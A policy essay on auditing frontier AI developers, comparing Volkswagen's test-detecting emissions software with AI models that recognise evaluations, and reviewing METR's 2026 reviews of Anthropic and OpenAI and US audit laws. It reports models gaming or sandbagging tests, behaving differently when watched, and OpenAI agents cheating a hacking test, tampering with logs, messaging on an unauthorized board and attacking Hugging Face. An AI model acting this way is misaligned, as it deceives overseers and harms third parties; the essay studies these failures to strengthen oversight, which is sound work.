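The California recommendations include two ways to force a remedy. First, state officials could order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, and the company could challenge the order in court afterward. This would suit an emergency like the escape of OpenAI's models, but not a case like Davis-Besse in late 2001, when officials had good reason to worry but no proof. The second way is more useful in such cases. Wiblin reports that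 companies would have to prove that they comply with the rules, and that if one could not, a court could bar it from developing any more models until it did.

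## Volkswagen's emissions software: products that behave differently under test

A resident inspector at an AI developer can check that testers have the same version of a model that staff will get, but a check like that would not have exposed Volkswagen. The diesel cars it submitted for American emissions tests carried the same software as the cars it sold. They passed for seven model years because the software ran the engine differently in a laboratory than on the road.

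### How the software recognized the laboratory

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. To check a car against the legal limit, a laboratory puts it on rollers, and a driver follows a published second-by-second speed pattern. The wheels spin, but nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software monitored steering position, speed, running time and air pressure, and switched on full emission controls when they matched the test. In normal driving it cut back those controls, which saved fuel or cleaning fluid and reduced wear on parts.

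The cars emitted up to 40 times as much NOx on the road as the standard allowed, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The first accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States (Automotive Fleet, *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs*, 2015).

The test procedure was public, so engineers could program cars for it. The manufacturer also supplied the test car and knew where it was going. In the United States, manufacturers ran most of the tests themselves and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some of them. In Europe, a manufacturer could choose which country's authority would approve its car, and it paid the testing company that ran or witnessed the test.

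The software would have worked no matter who paid for the test. The EPA's own laboratory had no need to please Volkswagen, and it would have got clean readings too. The re-checks that worked in Gujarat would also have failed, because a second team repeating the same measurement would have triggered the same switch. The detection probability d in the deterrence condition was close to zero, so more tests or bigger fines would have made little difference. Payment by the manufacturer probably removed any reason for testers to try something the procedure did not require, such as driving the car on the road.

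### Measuring cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable analyzers. The council hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while the third car, from a different manufacturer, mostly met it.

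The results came out in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not confess until September 2015. In between, it blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found their emissions still too high. The federal and state agencies then refused to approve the 2016 diesels without an explanation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that Volkswagen then admitted the cars had a second engine setting intended only for certification tests. Outsiders could measure the gap between test and road emissions, but learning the cause took a regulator with the power to block sales.

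Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding checks for such software to its own tests (Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*). It did not tell them what the checks were.

In 2016 Britain's transport department tested 37 diesel cars from many manufacturers. It found no test-detecting software outside the Volkswagen group, yet the newest models averaged about six times the NOx limit on the road. Manufacturers had tuned their engines to laboratory conditions, and some cut back emission controls in cool weather. A test that covers too few conditions can therefore mislead even if the product doesn't detect it.

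Since 2017 the European Union has required new models to pass a road test with portable analyzers. At first cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on this test, and from 2020 up to 1.43 times. National authorities must now also check cars already in use, and the European Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Roadside measurements in European cities show much lower NOx from diesels that had to pass the road test than from the previous generation. Emissions can still rise in conditions the road test leaves out, such as extreme cold or very hard acceleration.

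### What an AI developer can choose

If the subject of a test can tell that it is being tested, the results show how it behaves under test, which may differ from how it behaves otherwise. At an AI company, this problem applies to the developer, which knows when testers are coming, and separately to the model, which may recognize a test when it is given one.

A developer can get a flattering result without changing the model's behavior, for example by choosing which version the testers get. Apollo Research had three days with what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls a "near-final, representative" version of the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. That version was probably a fair substitute, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it was representative.

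The developer also sets the conditions under which its model is tested. In one set of simulated office tasks, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases 18.8% of the time. When OpenAI added the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Both figures are accurate and OpenAI published both, but a developer that wanted to look safe could publish only the lower one. In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer can easily get a reassuring score by giving testers few attempts and poor tools.

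A developer can report selectively without making a false statement. In the earlier hacking test, the developer must hold a model back if it completes more than 20 of 100 tasks. A model with a 22% chance of completing each task will score 20 or lower more than a third of the time. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, that score will be within the limit about three times in four.

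Volkswagen's software was illegal, but a developer that makes choices like these may not break any rule, because the American laws leave most test conditions to the company. A regulator could fix this by requiring developers to register the number of runs and the settings before testing starts, and to report every run.

### When the model recognizes the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that made its cars behave differently under test. An AI model doesn't need such code, because it can recognize a test from invented data, odd replies from a tool or an obstacle that looks deliberately placed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 was asked to sort records of its own sessions into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional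 test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, but newer models increasingly do. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Because of this high awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

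Researchers have found that models act on this recognition in opposite ways. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same statement barely changed the previous version's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

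Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real work (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

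Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it did so 23% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. The test situations matched the real ones only approximately, but the result is a problem for AI inspectors, who don't know whether to correct a score up or down. With diesel cars, regulators could assume that emissions would be higher on the road than in the laboratory.

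A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

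Researchers learn most of this from the reasoning that models write down, and that evidence is becoming less reliable. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and able to underperform in tests undetected when told to. Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more often than its researchers can detect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

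The developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests than in use, so fines for hiding the difference are not enough. A regulator can require the developer to measure the difference, as OpenAI says it has started to do, and to report it.

### Countermeasures and the access they need

| Check | What it can reveal | Does it need legal access? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the tested model to the one in use | A substituted or altered model | Yes, to weights, settings and server records |
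| Sampling from real use | Behavior that staged tests miss | Yes, for private conversations and internal use |
| Repeating the company's tests | Weak effort and selective reporting | Only for unreleased models and versions without safeguards |
| Reading training records | Practice on the test itself | Yes |

Without legal powers, an outsider needs the company's permission for most of this.

To check that the deployed model is the one that was tested, testers can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. An inspector can later have the calculation repeated on randomly chosen servers. The record should also cover the model's standing instructions, tools and filters, and any rule that sends requests to different models, since a developer could pass a test by mixing two failing models, as in Singh and colleagues' theorem. Companies often compress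 a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the fingerprint, so regulators should respond to a mismatch by asking for an explanation and a partial retest before considering a penalty. This check can detect a firm substituting a different model but not a model that recognizes tests, and it would have cleared Volkswagen's cars for the same reason.

The nearest equivalent to a road test for an AI model is to take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2, when asked, classed about 5% of its replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. When the rate of some misbehavior later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

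For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehavior per 100,000 replies, when the true rate was 35.2. Rare failures are even harder to forecast, because one that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The disasters that safety frameworks cover are likely to be rare too.

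Replays are also less realistic when a model works with files and tools, because another model has to invent the tools' replies. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI still found fewer serious violations with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol after it excluded every case in which either model showed such awareness, but this exclusion misses cases in which a model notices the test and doesn't write that down.

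Outsiders can replay public collections of conversations, and Williams and colleagues found that these gave useful but weaker forecasts. Developers hold the best data. A law could let inspectors choose the sample and run the replays on the developer's machines. Inspectors would then read only the flagged conversations, and most users' messages would stay private.

If an independent team repeats the company's test exactly, the model may recognize it again. Testers should follow the EPA and vary the conditions without announcing how. They could give the model each task in two forms, one that is plainly a test and one built from real work, and report the difference. For a gap as wide as the 34% and 7% that peralice found, about 30 runs of each form would usually be enough. Rare behavior takes far more runs to detect. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the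 failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only in situations where the model behaves as it does in real use.

Good tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Each developer produces about three new models a year, so a regulator would need a steady supply of new tests and would have to keep them out of training data.

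OpenAI reports that it finished training Astra before it built its test of whether models respect warnings. Astra continued past a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement means much less if Astra was trained on similar tasks, and only someone with the training logs can check. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors mention training data and earlier versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but these contracts give regulators no rights.

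Training records can show when a model began reasoning about tests more often and whether the company noticed, but they are unlikely to show why. Volkswagen's second engine setting was a specific piece of software that an expert could find, but a model may learn what tests look like from millions of ordinary documents, in which case no inspector could trace that knowledge to a single one.

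## Outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Most checks that could reveal a model behaving differently when tested need access that the developer can refuse. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside reviewers access, on terms the companies largely controlled. METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators now have desks at Anthropic, did most of the reviewing.

### A review based on Anthropic's own report

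Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. One section covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low".

Anthropic engaged METR to review one section of its Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and spent no days on site. METR had more information for its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic also supplied other materials, including a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

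Anthropic could veto the October review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The reviewers say Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

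The two judgments are compatible. In a hypothetical case, reviewers who know only what the models can do are 90% sure that the risk is low. A company's report would conclude "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. Reading a report that concludes "low" should then raise the reviewers' confidence only to 91%. They would agree with its conclusion, but mostly because of what they already knew about the models.

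The method's weakness starts to matter as models improve. If reviewers are only 50% sure beforehand that a more capable model poses a low risk, the same kind of report raises their confidence to 54%. A report whose methods would detect a high risk nine times out of ten would raise it to 90%.

Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of their behavior and is unknown to the company. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and tests of how they behave. If the reasons were independent and each halved the odds of hidden misalignment, together they would cut the odds sixteenfold. But if models recognize tests, several of the reasons could fail at once, which could make the argument less informative than it looks. Anthropic lists this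 possibility among the report's limitations.

A regulator should ask reviewers for their best estimate of the risk and for how likely the company's methods were to reveal a higher risk if there was one. The estimate should expire when a more capable model arrives. A finding that the risk is probably low, but that the evidence could not have shown otherwise, would fall short of the reasonable assurance of safety that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have demanded at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

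Anthropic wrote the report and was also METR's client. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission, may request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. If it did, the reviewers would answer to someone other than the managers whose work they were judging.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

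After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

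The investigators examined the agents' behavior, reasoning and messages, mostly from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had chosen as the scope of the incident. In a statement on redactions, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

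In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI agents found a general way to cheat on a hacking test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had put the number at one or two.

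The investigators published a 91-page report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its analysis. With a narrow question and intact records, the three investigators corrected the public account in a few weeks, but they were much less able to say what the agents were trying to do. Greenblatt admitted afterward that the field lacks good ways to understand groups of agents working together.

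### When auditors hand the reading to AI

Three people each reading one message a minute for six ten-hour days would get through about 10,800 messages, or 15% of the total. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (Mother Jones).

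Future auditors will have to do the same, since developers' agents produce far more text than people can read. But they can measure how often their tools are wrong. If a person spends five hours rereading 300 randomly chosen messages that the tools marked as harmless and finds no mistakes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the tools wrongly cleared fewer than 1%. But 1% of 70,000 is 700 messages, and any one of them might hold important evidence. Auditors can also plant a few incriminating messages among the real ones and count how many the tools flag. They should publish the results of both checks.

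If auditors use an AI model from the company under review, it may share the blind spots of the models it is examining, while using a rival's model would mean sending confidential files to a competitor. Anthropic's August report includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors of reasoning, but it is poor evidence of whether Claude can be trusted. Auditors could instead run a model with downloadable weights on a machine inside the developer's building, though it will be somewhat weaker.

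### What METR asked for and what OpenAI gave

On October 14, METR proposed how developers should work with it on the risk of losing control of AI. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three questions. What do a developer's internal incidents show about misalignment, and might training be suppressing evidence of something worse? Could the company's internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them? How much is AI speeding up the company's own research?

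The next day Anthropic announced employee-level access for six METR staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company announced its arrangements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model).

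| METR's request | OpenAI, November | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|
| Code and infrastructure access like that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code | "Agreed access" for METR; approved models and documents for Transluce; undefined "deep access" for Goodfire | Internal systems, roughly as its own risk teams have; model architecture is off limits |
| Private interviews with staff | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to and approves Transluce's contacts in advance | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
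| Study of internal incidents and training | Narrower than METR's proposal, by OpenAI's own account | METR may report on risks, incidents and practices |
| Timely publication | OpenAI had sought significant control over publication in the October talks | No veto; narrowly defined cuts |
| Openness about limits on access and about redactions | OpenAI disclosed the narrower scope in a footnote | METR may publicly dispute a cut without revealing what it hid |

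OpenAI had already allowed a practical test of METR's question about catching harmful agents. According to METR's list of updates, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. One METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Such exercises directly address the doubt METR raised about Anthropic's report, because they show what the monitoring misses when someone is trying to get past it.

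So far there is little to judge about the November arrangements except their terms. Apollo is due to work within OpenAI for four months, ending in March 2027.

### Reasons for refusing access

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each ground has something to it.

Intellectual property is the hardest issue, because the same facts can reveal both how a company builds its models and the risk. Anthropic cut key evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its research from a METR report published in November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That concern is about safety as well as money, since a faster race would make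 every developer more dangerous. But it is a stronger reason to withhold facts from the public than from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets on such terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

Outside evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce this risk by having evaluators read sensitive files only on its own hardware, as METR's staff at Anthropic do.

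An outsider can't easily check whether a request is infeasible. Some requests are impossible, for example when a company has deleted an old version of a model. A reviewer should be able to hear the company's explanation from the engineer responsible and report that the company gave it.

None of the three grounds explains why OpenAI should choose whom assessors interview. An engineer bound by confidentiality can answer questions about a safety test as safely as one the company has picked. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people above all, because getting a million documents is as useless to them as getting none (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

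### The critics' case against the reviewers

Some critics think that better terms would not be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, shares the doubts about METR's size and lack of legal powers, and also argues that it is too close to Anthropic. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding evaluators among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Mother Jones objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and kept the final say over much of what they investigate. (Its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

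METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that developers have captured it, since a captured reviewer would probably have written something milder. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR's October verdict was also critical. METR takes no pay from developers for these assessments, although they supply model access and computing credits, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments.

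METR depends on a few companies for access to the material it studies, so a company could punish it by withdrawing that access, without touching its budget. Reviewers also lack legal powers, so a company that can end an arrangement at will can do so just when they are about to find something.

Employee-level access may distort the tests. Transluce reported in August that models behaved differently depending on who they inferred was asking, and tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator should run part of every test from an account that looks like an ordinary customer's.

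### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that can be applied to these reviews. The levels rate the audit rather than the company, so a careful developer can receive a low-level audit.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited non-public information, with heavy reliance on the company's account | Mainly how a particular system performs, if that account is true | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
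| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Proposed as the near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | Deep access, with few assumptions taken on trust | The same, across all relevant systems and processes, with greater confidence | No |
| 4 | Enough to check whether the company is hiding something | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

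Brundage and colleagues count the model and its internals, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff as part of an auditor's access, in proportion to the level that the auditor is aiming for. Several of Brundage's coauthors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, so these organizations helped design the scale on which they would be graded.

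A level-4 auditor would have to establish that the logs are complete and that the company isn't training another model elsewhere. No one can yet do that reliably for a company with many data centers. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to make the top two levels possible.

METR's October review falls short of level 1, in my reading of the scale's requirements.

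## Laws and bills that make developers hire auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside reviewers voluntarily in 2026, and either company could end its arrangement. Legislators have begun to make outside audits mandatory. Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would go further, but it had not passed by December 2026. California has set rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors voluntarily.

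| Arrangement | Who needs an audit | Who picks and pays | What the auditor checks | How often | Who sees the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developer | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | State officials and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
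| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | – | – | Up to $1 million for a first breach of other duties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody (audits are voluntary) | Company | Controls that state law requires | No set interval | The client; the auditor keeps a copy for ten years | An auditor can lose its registration |
| White House accord | The six signatories | Developer | Whether internal controls work | No set interval | A committee of the company's board | None |
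| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly | Federal officials and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Developer, from a list of licensed bodies | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | At least every six months | The Commerce Department and the developer at once; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million a day |

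Wherever an audit takes place, the developer picks and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely resembles the California and New York laws but adds an audit requirement. Advocates pushed unsuccessfully for audits in those states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Each year, an auditor must check whether the developer followed the Act's main section, which includes keeping to the developer's own safety framework, but does not have to judge whether that framework is good.

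The Act gives the auditor the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The auditor's report must describe material departures from the rules, assess whether the people in charge of the framework have real authority, and disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest. The developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the audit's result, but it can hire a different auditor the next year.

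The Act lets auditors see "all materials reasonably necessary", but the clause does not mention interviews or the use of the developer's systems. A developer could therefore hand over its test reports and refuse to let auditors interview the testers. State officials have no right to the full report and receive a copy with the developer's redactions, so they would struggle to check the auditor's work. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

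The fines are too small to deter a developer from skipping a test worth $300 million, and they may not even deter one from skipping the audit. If an audit costs $5 million, the price assumed earlier for a deep inspection, a developer that hired nobody and paid the maximum fine would save $4 million the first time and $2 million each later time. The damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit by the attorney general would outweigh those savings, which is probably why most developers will comply.

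### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after lawmakers removed its main incentive. Under that incentive, which appeared in an early version, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Some commentary, including LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, incorrectly reports that the bill failed.

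The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Companies don't have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a modest reason to volunteer, but a lenient audit may help in court almost as much as a strict one unless the other side's lawyers can explain the difference. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates. The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a sensible way to get expertise, but it carries the same risk as the aviation committee that a Boeing employee co-chaired.

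The companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits controls that California law requires, whether or not they are an IVO. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell such an audit in the state without registering. According to Mondaq, auditors may not check their own earlier work or take a job where a financial, business or employment interest would likely impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. For example, an evaluator who left Anthropic's testing team could not audit Anthropic's tests for a year.

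California's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois, which bar the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other but do not clearly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. Unlike Illinois, however, California does not require audits. An auditor who checks a San Francisco company's framework for Illinois may still have to register in California, because the audit will cover controls that SB 53 also requires.

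AB 1405 sets a deadline of January 1, 2029 for opening the registry, according to CalMatters, but Newsom's September order brought it forward. Sources differ on the new date. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives December 1, 2027. Mondaq gives that date in one passage and May 1, 2027 in another, probably by mistake, since the criteria for IVOs are due on May 1.

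Connecticut is trying something similar. LawAI reports that a law enacted in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully shield them. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

### Auditors hired before there is a standard

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It calls for four layers of oversight, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists as internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding,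 but it has no legal force.

In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, so an auditor who signs in December cannot know what standards the client's controls will have to meet. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

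The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably satisfy it with the reviewers they already have. The accord may do more at the other four companies, whose boards will start receiving outside reports and can't easily claim not to have seen them. But a board answers to shareholders, who share the gains from an early launch and bear only part of the losses from a disaster.

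### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This would fix a weakness of the state laws, which require a company to keep its promises even if it has promised very little.

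**The annual compliance audit.** The bill's hiring terms match those in Illinois almost word for word, so the auditor would be just as dependent on the developer. Auditors would not be licensed and would need only "demonstrated competence". The bill improves on Illinois by giving them access to staff and systems as well as documents. One clause would send federal officials only a redacted report, but another would require the developer to send the Under Secretary the full version of anything it redacts.

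Fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues would deter some violations much more than others. A developer that refused an audit for a year could owe $365 million. A developer that gained $300 million by skipping a test, then ran it 30 days late after the auditor noticed, would owe at most $30 million. If auditors caught half of all skipped tests, the violation would have to last at least 600 days before the expected fine matched the gain.

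The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO for an adequacy assessment, which would judge whether their frameworks, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only employees use. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. The assessment addresses the problem that a company can fully comply with a poor plan.

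The bill's test for "good enough" is much weaker than it sounds. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring $100 billion of benefits, and there is a 9% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $90 billion, so the model passes. The developer would also supply most of the evidence about benefits, and it has an incentive to be optimistic. A limit on acceptable risk would be harder to argue around, but there is no agreed limit.

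An IVO would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would stop a developer from withholding a bad report or negotiating over it after delivery. The bill does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, so the rules should require IVOs to record any changes they make at the developer's request.

After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommended fixes. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. But the bill never plainly requires the developer to carry out the fixes, and it leaves the Under Secretary to decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 findings still open, so this gap deserves as much attention as who pays the auditor.

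If an IVO finds that a new capability or a change to the model has made an earlier conclusion wrong, it must report this within seven days. The rule suits the industry because an audit can go out of date within weeks.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an IVO's findings or check on repairs. This is the bill's closest equivalent to the re-checks in Gujarat. But the bill does not require a different IVO to do the work, and an IVO asked to reproduce its own findings will probably confirm them. It also sets no minimum number of re-checks, so a busy or friendly Under Secretary could order none.

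An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. Boeing's representatives had no comparable duty to pass on their concerns. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a developer that expects its IVO to report has less to gain from keeping quiet.

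The duty still depends on the IVO's willingness to make a finding that could stop its client's business. A reluctant IVO could easily justify not making one by saying the "imminent" threshold hasn't been met. Three days is also a long time if a model is already attacking another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

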